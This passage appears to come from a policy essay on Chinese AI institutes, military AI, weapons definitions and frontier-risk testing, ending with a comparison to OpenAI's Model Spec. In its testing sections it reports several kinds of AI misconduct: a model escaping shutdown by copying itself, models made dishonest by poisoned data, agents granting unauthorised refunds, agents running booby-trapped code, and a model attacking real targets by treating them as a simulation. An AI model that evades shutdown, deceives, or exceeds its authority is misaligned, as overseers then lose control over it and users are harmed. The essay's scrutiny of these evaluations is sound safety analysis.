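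The audiences also don't divide neatly into Chinese and foreign. Yuan's article appeared on a site run by China News Service, a state agency that writes largely for Chinese people overseas and foreigners with links to China. Zhu gave his most combative speech at an international conference and published his most conciliatory recent text in the Party's main newspaper. In that text he offers a common language for comparing civilisations without arguing about which is right, and hopes to dispel the myth that any is superior. A few paragraphs later he writes that competition over AGI is ultimately competition between cultures.

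Neither the English home page nor the *Science* feature mentions the military uses or the "cognitive confrontation" that Zhu listed for the CPPCC. A foreign scientist deciding whether to work with BIGAI would probably want to know that its director presented AGI to the state in those terms.

Zhu's messages come closest to conflicting over speed. At a 2023 conference on AI safety, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked him how people could keep AGI agents under control. Zhu answered that developers should start by restricting an agent's abilities and values and then loosen the limits gradually, much as engineers first kept robots in cages. That same year, he urged the state to move faster so that China might reach AGI first. China could do both as long as safety testing never took longer than its lead over the next competitor. If testing took longer, someone would have to decide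 whether to loosen the limits early, and an official who had been promised a strategic advantage might not want to wait.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Specialists disagree about whether China's leadership shares Zhu's goal. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. It examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that most concerned routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. CSET also reports that BIGAI's sponsors see the institute as a key element in global competition.

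Johnson thinks AGI is a top priority of the Party, and points to plans and contests around the country. Beijing's 2023 measures called for "new paths toward AGI", a contest in Anhui province attracted more than 300 teams, and Shanghai announced an AGI programme in April 2025. That August, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for using AI throughout the economy, with milestones up to 2035. Johnson sees spreading today's AI and building AGI as two parts of a single strategy.

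Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the government cares mainly about adoption. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it, which is close to Zhu's opinion. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, adds that the 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once in passing and that the "AI+" plan doesn't mention it directly. He argues that when officials use the term 通用人工智能, they generally mean general-purpose AI. This is a serious problem for Johnson, as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a LessWrong post, also points out, because many of the local programmes he lists may have had nothing to do with matching human intelligence.

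The evidence for Chan's translation argument is more mixed than he suggests. One of his main examples is a 2023 *People's Daily* article that explained the term after the Politburo had used it. The article contrasts general AI with systems built for a single task, which supports him. But it also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can draw inferences as people do, which sounds a lot like AGI. Zhu's essay in the same newspaper defines the term as a system that equals or surpasses people at any cognitive task. Although a scientist's essay isn't policy, readers of the Party's own newspaper have therefore seen the term used in its ambitious sense.

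Chan's evidence about Beijing's conduct is stronger. Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese manufacturers, even though the United States relaxed its restrictions on selling them. It hasn't taken over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba to pool their computing power. It also encourages companies to release their best models for anyone to download, which would make a decisive lead harder to protect. In April, Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. The latest five-year plan does make "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry, according to Brookings.

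Beijing has limited chip imports and accepted slower progress while its own chip industry catches up. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected the winner to take everything, would buy every chip it could get, so the limits are good evidence that Beijing is not sprinting towards AGI. They are only weak evidence that it does not want AGI, because a government that wanted AGI but put national autonomy (*zizhu*) first might make the same choice.

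Part of the case Chan made in February is also out of date. He wrote that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than a break in human history. Since then Xi has warned of losing control of AI, though he still calls it a tool, and TC260 has written of signs that AI is accelerating its own development, which electricity does not do. But officials can fear such a technology without wanting to build it, and neither statement sets AGI as a target.

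Several Chinese companies talk about AGI much more openly. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder saying that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive expects to go beyond it to superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, who wants to give a model "hands and feet" so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. Zhang's aim resembles BIGAI's programme more than Zhu's talk of a unique path would suggest. China could reach AGI through companies like these even if its leaders never make it a national goal.

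CSET and its critics are mostly answering different questions. CSET has good evidence that Chinese scientists are working towards AGI with state support, and Chan, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have good evidence that the leadership isn't treating it as a race, at least in public. Johnson's claim that AGI is a top priority has the weakest support because it depends heavily on an ambiguous term. Most likely, Beijing is funding BIGAI as one bet among several and putting far more effort into using the AI it already has.

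The biggest gap in this evidence is China's defence sector, which Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged he can't see into, according to the LessWrong post. Chan's test of openness may also become harder to apply if Beijing begins to restrict the release of powerful models, as Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects it to do after Xi's speech. Outsiders would then have to work out whether it is protecting a lead or preventing misuse.

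## Does the same language appear in military human-machine teaming?

Much of the same language appears in military discussions. Writers in China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expect officers and machines to make decisions together, and Chinese diplomats describe acceptable weapons as reliable and manageable. But this doesn't show that the institutes work for the PLA. A contract, a grant or a named military partner would be better evidence, and an institute's own statements can also help. Research on similar subjects is the easiest evidence to find but the weakest, because a robot that searches collapsed buildings can be used to find either survivors or enemies.

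For example, the game with the commander and three scouts looks military, but its military funding came from the United States.

### American funding for Zhu's research

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge one grant for the game, from a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The National Science Foundation, which funds civilian science in the United States, also lists the paper under one of its awards. By the time the paper appeared, one researcher worked for the self-driving car company Cruise, another had ties to Amazon and a third worked for BIGAI. The team put its code and data in a public archive, so the PLA could use them without asking permission.

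Zhu received American funding for much more than this game. In January 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) and another congressional committee opened an inquiry into the funding. Citing a *Newsweek* investigation, they said projects led by Zhu had received at least $30 million in federal grants. Two of these grants, worth $1.2 million in total, came from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, the year after Zhu moved to China. The committees demanded documents from UCLA, the NSF and the Defense Department.

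*Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the agencies had already answered *Newsweek*. The NSF said it had become aware of the risks of Zhu's foreign affiliations only near the end of his funding. The Defense Department said the grants involved many researchers and pointed to the benefits of international collaboration. The committees don't seem to have published any findings about Zhu since.

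American military money therefore helped to develop ideas that BIGAI now promotes, and CSET adds that several of the institute's leading scientists trained under US government programmes. This is evidence of where the ideas came from, but little evidence of who uses them in China. The committee did repeat one claim about Chinese military work, that Zhu took a position at a Beijing university whose main goal is to support military research. Its public summary doesn't name the university, but the description doesn't fit Peking University or Tsinghua, the two that Zhu declared in the scouts paper.

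### The accusation against BAAI

The US government made a more direct accusation against BAAI when it added the institute to its Entity List in March 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Anyone selling BAAI a product covered by American export rules, including some products made abroad, now needs a licence, which will probably be refused.

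The bureau named no model, chip or military customer. Officials can list an organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of government departments can add a name by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. The listing shows that most of the committee found the case convincing, but outsiders can't judge whether they were right.

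BAAI said it was shocked by its addition to the US export control list, and called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also described itself as a "private" non-profit, which is an odd word for an institute with such strong support from the city of Beijing, though it may refer to how BAAI is registered. In *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), BAAI defends itself by pointing to its openness. It had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and people had downloaded the models more than 600 million times.

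Openness is a reasonable defence against a charge of secrecy, but not against the one about chips. It also means the PLA could use BAAI's models without BAAI's help. The state arms maker Norinco has unveiled a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI, according to a Reuters review in The Jerusalem Post. Chinese defence researchers have also customised Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. As Meta's case shows, finding a BAAI model in a Chinese weapon wouldn't be enough to prove that BAAI was a military partner.

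### What about the other institutes?

BIGAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi's two safety bodies seem to have no public contracts with the PLA and no publicly named military partners. There are some indirect connections. CSET found that 11 of the top 15 winners of the PLA's AI contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also did well, but the Academy has more than a hundred institutes, so this doesn't show that the Institute of Automation, where Zeng works, won any contracts.

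The Institute of Automation has documented ties to the police. *Eyes Wide Open* (Stoff and Tiffert, 2021) uses it as a case study of an organisation pursuing beneficial and "reprehensible" research at the same time, and describes partnerships between parts of the institute and public security bodies. BIGAI's cyber-defence exercise was also for the Ministry of Public Security. Foreign researchers have good reason to be careful, but these ties are to the police rather than the PLA.

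The lack of public contracts is only mildly reassuring, because classified work would not leave a public record. The PLA publishes thousands of unclassified requests for AI, so an institute that did a lot of ordinary work for it might well have left one.

The institutes' leaders have said more about military AI than can be learned from their contracts. Zhu told the CPPCC in 2023 that AGI would transform military affairs, which makes it hard to present BIGAI's goal as purely civilian. Zeng argued for restraint when he briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023. He said that people must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, called for sufficient and effective human control over all AI-enabled weapons, and warned against overloading the people responsible for that control.

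### What the PLA wants from its machines

The PLA calls its current modernisation programme "intelligentisation" (智能化), meaning the use of AI throughout the armed forces. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study of Chinese military debates, describes "human-machine collaborative decision making" as the expected norm in future wars, with officers and AI each making up for what the other lacks. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) finds the same idea in the 2020 edition of a strategy textbook from China's National Defence University, which treats collaboration between people and machines as a way to decide faster and better than the enemy. This is close to the "hybrid" intelligence of the State Council's 2017 plan, except that the military version involves an opponent.

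Procurement documents are more specific. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many are for decision support systems, which gather information and suggest what to do. Some of these systems would forecast social unrest and political tension abroad from news and social media, while others would help choose targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

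Most of the projects were small and due within three to six months, which suggests they were more experiments than finished weapons. The documents are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual requests, so readers cannot check the quotations.

The request for 80 aircraft shows how "human control" can become a formality. Zeng's warning about overload applies here, because an operator who spent ten seconds checking each aircraft would need more than 13 minutes for one round of checks, and a missile could arrive sooner. The operator would in effect be supervising the software that supervises the aircraft, and would have to rely on it to report anything that mattered.

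### Can a commander trust the advice?

The PLA is enthusiastic about AI but also has doubts. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American think tank RAND, find that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to recognise that fitting AI into the armed forces will be difficult and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. CSET had earlier used 59 Chinese journal articles by officers, defence engineers and academics to describe the obstacles those writers saw. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, reports that writers linked to the PLA see both risks and benefits in using generative AI for intelligence work. The company thinks the PLA has probably noticed the limits of general-purpose models, and is turning to models trained specifically for intelligence.

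Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, asks in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) whether the PLA's enthusiasm for AI is still excessive.

The PLA has a particular reason to fear that commanders will trust AI too much. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. But the officers who most need this support because of poor judgement are also less likely to notice when it is wrong.

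Commanders could also trust machines too little, and the PLA's structure may encourage this. Political commissars share authority with commanders, and Party committees make a unit's major decisions. An officer who follows a machine's advice and loses a battle would have to explain this to the Party. Ignoring the machine may feel safer, particularly if nobody can say how it produced that advice. Too much trust and too little could exist in the same army, with junior officers accepting whatever appears on the screen and their superiors discounting it.

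Party control also limits how far the PLA can replace commanders with AI. According to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, but scientists at a National Defence University college in Shijiazhuang have built a virtual commander that leads simulated wars and is confined to the laboratory. It is modelled on human commanders, including their weaknesses. The ban presumably protects the Party's authority at least as much as it protects against malfunctions, and it still allows an AI to recommend every move to a human commander who always agrees.

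### Five features of an unacceptable weapon

China set out its position on autonomous weapons in a paper for UN talks in Geneva in April 2018 and developed it in another paper in July 2022. The 2022 paper divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable types and lists five basic features of the unacceptable type. The table applies these features to a hypothetical drone that finds and attacks enemy radars without human approval, while an operator watches and can call it back.

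| Feature | What China means by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, because it looks only for radars |
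| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected | No, because its software is fixed |

China's definition is usually read to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, which is one of 32 possible combinations. The imaginary drone has one of the five. If the enemy jammed its radio link, the operator would lose control of it and it would have three, but it still wouldn't count as unacceptable.

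China's definition rules out a weapon that cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and might develop in ways its owner hadn't foreseen. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, with or without AI. China's support for a treaty was also narrow, since in 2018 its delegation favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing or producing them.

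A government could sincerely support a ban based on these five features and still buy nearly everything on the PLA's wish list, which makes some apparent contradictions less puzzling. For example, in September 2024 He Lei, a retired general and former deputy head of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, called for UN restrictions on AI in warfare. The Jamestown Foundation contrasts this with the PLA's adaptation of Llama and suspects that Beijing isn't really interested in reducing the risks.

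The definition has some merit because it identifies the most frightening kind of weapon, and a narrow ban that powerful countries accept may do more good than a broad one they ignore. The definition would be much stronger if any one of the last four features were enough to make a lethal weapon unacceptable.

In the 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats set much the same requirements for weapons as officials set for chatbots. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, provided that it remains under human control, it complies with the laws of war and people can suspend it at any time. It must also be "secure, credible, reliable and manageable". The English differs slightly, but these terms are presumably *anquan*, *kexin* and *kekong* again, with "reliable" (可靠) added.

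### Who decides to use nuclear weapons?

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the US president, met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was an unusually clear agreement between two rivals on a danger from AI, but it was only one sentence long and didn't define control or give either side a way to check the other's systems.

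The statement covers the decision but not the steps that lead to it. A country could keep its promise while AI detected an apparent launch, judged the enemy's intentions and recommended a response to a leader with ten minutes to decide. If the leader had no time to question any of this, the human decision might add little. The PLA's interest in using AI to interpret world events makes this more than a theoretical problem. Probasco and colleagues warn that greater reliance on such systems could complicate efforts to control escalation, because AI might have to process a signal before it reached the foreign leader it was meant for.

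Little had come of the statement by early 2026. According to The Wire China (2025), the Trump administration's blacklisting of BAAI in March 2025 was likely to make international cooperation on AI risks harder. In February 2026 some 35 countries endorsed principles for military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, but China and the United States did not. Probasco and colleagues wrote that month that the two governments were unlikely to make binding commitments, but recommended continued talks about decision support systems, which might at least produce minimum technical standards.

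### Two kinds of autonomy and trust

In China's weapons papers, "autonomy" means that nobody intervenes while a machine carries out its task. BIGAI wants a machine that is autonomous in the sense that it decides what its task should be. A missile that nobody can recall is autonomous in the weapons papers' sense, although it does not choose its target. A household robot that chooses its own chores but stops when its owner tells it to is autonomous only in BIGAI's sense. The imaginary drone is somewhere in between, since it chooses which radar to attack but not whether to attack radars.

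A weapon with BIGAI's kind of autonomy would be more alarming than the drone, but China's definition wouldn't necessarily rule it out. The feature in the definition closest to that kind of autonomy is evolution. BIGAI treats learning to cope with the unforeseen as a mark of general intelligence, whereas China's diplomats consider much the same ability a warning sign in weapons. They would still allow it in a weapon that people could switch off.

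Trust also differs. In the scouts game, the experimenters gave the commanders their values as a "mission". This suits an army better than a home, because officers are supposed to pursue the priorities they are given. A system that learned a general's personal priorities, such as a reluctance to risk troops, might serve the general well but alarm the Party.

An enemy also has reasons to interfere with trust in a military system. A household robot's owner can learn from experience how reliable it is, but a commander can't rely on experience as much, because an opponent may know how to deceive the system and be waiting to do so until it matters.

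The PLA treats emotions, beliefs and values as part of a "cognitive domain" of warfare, and has requested tools for making deepfakes and for psychological operations. Zeng's team worried that machines that can infer what people think could also manipulate them, but in psychological operations that ability would be an advantage.

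## Do the institutes' published tests match what they say?

Shanghai AI Laboratory treats AI's ability to manipulate people as a danger and has tested leading models for it. It has done more than the other state-affiliated institutes to back up its warnings with published tests. Zeng Yi's organizations have their own benchmark, but BIGAI and BAAI seem to have little comparable work.

### Yellow lines and red lines

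The laboratory's tests follow its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI and released in July 2025. Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the framework as a model for developers to adopt voluntarily. The framework covers four kinds of risk: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks such as AI agents colluding with each other.

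The framework makes the laboratory's earlier red and yellow lines more specific. A red line is now an outcome such as AI "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and a yellow line is a particular threat that could lead to that outcome. Assessors consider where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm through it, and what it can do. The same skill in biology is more worrying in a chatbot open to anonymous users than in a system confined to one hospital.

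| Zone | Position | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

The yellow zone's main safeguards are hard to apply to open models. Checking who the users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing use all require the developer to control access. It loses that control once anyone can download the model's weights (its trained parameters), and it can't take the model back if it discovers a danger later. Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.ai addressed this in a companion document in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open model should count as crossing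 a line at a lower level of capability, because a skilled team can strip out its safeguards and pass the result to everyone else. It would allow only a restricted or staged release in the yellow zone and no release in the red zone.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. They promise to add it if that changes. But there is already an obvious reason for concern, since the developer of an open model can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

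### What the laboratory found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from seven Chinese and Western developers. No model crossed a red line. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covers 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several leading Chinese systems, though no single test included all 13.

| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 | Findings in February 2026 |
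|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Best score 0.335 out of 1 |
| Biological and chemical | Most models might be in the yellow zone | Not retested |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Models changed another model's opinion in 82–99% of trials |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little flawed training data made models much less honest |
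| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line | Agents learned unsafe shortcuts from experience |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | One older model escaped shutdown in 70% of runs |
| Collusion | No zone given | Not retested |

The 2026 update doesn't assign zones, so readers can't tell whether any of the newer models crossed a line. Liu and colleagues conclude only that current risks are "manageable".

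Their cyber test, PACEbench, gives a model hacking tools and 32 simulated targets containing real, publicly known software flaws. The model has five attempts at each. The total score is:

Score = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

A is the model's score on 17 single machines, B on seven networks of several machines, and C on five chains in which one break-in opens the way to the next. D is its score on three websites behind up-to-date firewalls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best:

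0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.335

In the last term, Claude and two other models each get credit for beating one of the three firewalls. Yet Liu and colleagues write that no model beat any of them. If they are right, Claude's score should be about 0.27. Their statement may be left over from an earlier version, but the discrepancy matters because a model that can get past working defences is more dangerous than one that can't.

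As a remedy, the researchers in the persuasion test trained two Qwen models to keep their position in an argument, which reduced the average shift in the models' opinions by 62 and 49 per cent. This training helps an AI resist persuasion but doesn't protect people from being persuaded by AI, and most of the models were in the yellow zone in 2025 because of their influence on people.

The laboratory's green ratings can be generous. In the 2025 tests, it placed most models in the green zone for deception, although about 83 per cent of models gave in to pressure and contradicted what they had earlier indicated they believed. In 2026 the researchers mixed wrong medical answers into otherwise clean training data. When these made up only 1 per cent of the mixture, one Qwen model's dishonesty rate on a general honesty test rose by roughly 30 percentage points. The update's key findings describe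 data cleaning as "effective", which is hard to reconcile with this result. The main text more cautiously describes it as necessary but insufficient.

Most of the new tests under the heading "Uncontrolled AI research and development" concern agents that stored records of what had worked before and used them in later tasks. Some learned to offer customers refunds that nobody had authorised. This is a more ordinary problem than the heading sounds like, which is AI improving itself beyond human control, the danger TC260 raised in its latest framework. In an experiment with only 40 cases in total, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in customer service rose from 0 to 100 per cent with these memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields tested.

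A larger experiment tested, in 371 cases, whether agents would use code from the internet that contained hidden attacks. They did so between 82 and 95 per cent of the time. A written reminder to be careful cut the figure to about 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left it at 87 per cent for Kimi K2. These results are useful to anyone deploying agents, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could take over its own development.

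Liu and colleagues also let agents rewrite their own core instructions after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They expected this to make the agents easier to attack, but when they gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models, all four became slightly or considerably harder to trick. They suspect that an unusual number of posts about security had made the agents more cautious. Each model faced only 30 attacks, so the smallest improvements amount to a single attack.

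The self-replication test is harder to interpret. The researchers asked an agent to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. In 70 per cent of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped by setting up an independent copy elsewhere on the same cluster of computers. The researchers counted this as completing the task, so the result shows that the model could copy itself and would do so when given this task, but not that it had its own goal of surviving. The test included only models from the 2025 list, so it provides no evidence about newer ones.

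### The other institutes

Zeng's institutes published a benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench*, in the same month as the Shanghai update. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who include Zeng, present it as a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks, which is close to Beijing-AISI's stated mission. So his institutes have built tests as well as setting out philosophy and red lines, at least for the "outside oversight" part of his programme. The second part requires machines to develop real empathy, which is much harder to test.

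BAAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable assessment of frontier risks. This fits its chairman's doubt that anyone would invest as much in dealing with risks as in development.

BIGAI's published safety work consists mainly of theory and small experiments. The Tong Test is a proposal, and neither ValuePlanner nor the game with the scouts tested whether an agent with its own drives would accept being switched off. BIGAI has said that agents should gain freedom only after proving safe and controllable, so this is the largest gap between its statements and its published tests. Its laboratory for safety and standards may have relevant results from the police ministry's cyber-defence exercise, but they don't appear to be public.

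### How much safety research is there?

Chinese safety research as a whole has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's database, as reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial share of them.

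These are national totals, and there seems to be no reliable current count for each institute. Such a count would also be easy to misread. *ForesightSafety Bench* has 21 authors, 19 of whom list both Beijing-AISI and the superalignment laboratory as affiliations, and most also list a laboratory at the Institute of Automation. A count by institution would include the same paper under all three. The number of papers also does not show whether developers use the results.

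### Who does the work of a national safety institute?

The British and American safety institutes test models, conduct research and work with foreign governments. In China, several bodies share these jobs. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* highlighted five of them, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. CAICT was already running a test platform, but the risks it tested for included gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality".

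CAICT has since moved closer to what foreign institutes do. According to Zhang and colleagues, it reported in November 2025 on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Qwen, and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT's benchmark now includes frontier risks. CAICT also launched a new round of safety evaluations for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

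The China AI Safety and Development Association has the better claim to the title but does less of the testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes. Its clearest achievement so far is bringing people together. In July 2025 it convened a session at the World AI Conference where companies updated their December 2024 safety pledge. Signatories promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed.

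Beijing-AISI also contributes to the diplomacy. Its researchers worked on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* with experts from several countries and a contributor from Shanghai AI Laboratory. TC260 has recently set up a working group on AI safety.

Concordia AI has no official role but does some of the most systematic monitoring. It gives models a "risk index" in four areas and tracks the highest index reached by any model so far. In the year covered by its first report in 2025, this maximum rose by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. A running maximum can never fall, so it would not reflect an improvement in the typical model. The same report does show that the GPT and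 Claude families stayed at low risk throughout.

In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia AI had just introduced a new version of its platform. The threshold also isn't necessarily a red line in the framework. Still, the announcement is a reason not to rely on the laboratory's 2025 finding that every model was in the green or yellow zone.

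Dividing the work among so many bodies can help because one test may reveal a weakness in another. But no single body clearly has both the duty to test a model for catastrophic risks and the power to stop its release. Zhang and colleagues recommend making tests for catastrophic risks compulsory, alongside the assessments that regulators already require before release.

### Has a test result ever held up a release?

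The best Chinese example comes from a company. In August 2026, six months after Liu and colleagues judged the threat from advanced autonomous cyberattacks to be low, Z.ai warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues add that Z.ai first let selected security partners examine the model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last.

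This was a real change to a release because of a dangerous capability. But two weeks is short, particularly since published weights can't be recalled. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test how dangerous an open model becomes after someone deliberately retrains it for harm, and such tests take time. They also present GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice in a document that Z.ai staff helped write.

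No published test by a state-affiliated institute is known to have delayed or changed a release. The tests in the Shanghai reports could hardly have done so, because the laboratory tested models that were already available. Many were open models, so a yellow rating for persuasion couldn't lead to "controlled deployment" of copies that people had already downloaded. The laboratory also has no authority over the companies that made the models it tested. It has authority over its own models, but neither report includes them. The laboratory could demonstrate much better that the framework works by publishing an assessment of its next major model before release, with a decision based on the result.

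The lack of known cases doesn't prove that the tests have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without publishing the results. If a developer quietly postponed a model or added safeguards after such a test, outsiders would see only an ordinary release, just as they would if it had ignored the results or never run a test. So the public record can't show that Chinese developers are careless, but it also provides no grounds for crediting them with precautions that nobody can check.

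Publishing a long risk report doesn't establish that an institute's tests match its statements either. Outside reviewers have judged Western laboratories' risk reports inadequate too, including part of Anthropic's, which METR, an American evaluation group, assessed in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

The Shanghai reports don't seem to have had an outside review of this kind. Concordia AI knows the subject well enough to provide one, but it helped write the framework. Outsiders can at least check what the laboratory has published, including firewall scores that contradict its conclusions.

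## How far do these framings differ from Western ones?

Control of AI is also a goal in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes red lines and tests for dangerous capabilities, and Xi Jinping wants AI "always under human control". The popular contrast between Chinese researchers who seek harmony with intelligent machines and Western ones who try to control them fits Zeng Yi and OpenAI fairly well, but it fits most of the others poorly.

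The contrast partly comes from comparing unlike things, such as a Chinese director's speech and an American company's rules for its products. Comparing institutes with laboratories and governments with governments is fairer, but still imperfect. OpenAI has to decide what a product with a vast number of users should do today, while BIGAI is mostly describing an agent it hopes to build.

### What OpenAI wants from its models

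OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. BIGAI wants agents to generate their own tasks from built-in values, and OpenAI's position on goals is almost the opposite. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI instead wants models to follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

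OpenAI reasons that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on everyone's behalf. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. Neither developers nor users can override a small set of hard rules, which mainly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command.

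The October revision moved OpenAI a little closer to BIGAI. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. BIGAI makes the same argument with its example of the robot and the crying baby. But OpenAI's models should use those values to work out what people want, whereas BIGAI's agents should use them to decide what to do in the first place.

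*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that warns models not to decide for themselves what a person truly wants or "what future society should choose". For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user might regret it, but shouldn't treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. The passage rules out much of Zeng's co-alignment, in which a superintelligence would help design the values of a future society, though there is no sign that OpenAI had Zeng in mind.

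Another new section requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to tell people when they disagree with a decision. The revised Spec also instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. This rule addresses the excuse that Claude Mythos 5 often gave for attacking real targets in the British institute's simulations of the July incident. Mowshowitz reasonably asks why the rule mentions only side effects.

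OpenAI's Model Spec describes intentions, as BIGAI's papers do. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that training can accidentally teach them behavior that differs from the Spec.

### Four questions, institute by institute

| | Should AI choose its own goals? | What earns trust? | What does "safety" cover? | Who decides which values count? |
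|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | Yes; this is part of its definition of AGI | Good values above all, then ability | Harm from an agent's values or actions; its safety laboratory also works on cyber defence | Developers choose the basic values, and the agent learns people's preferences |
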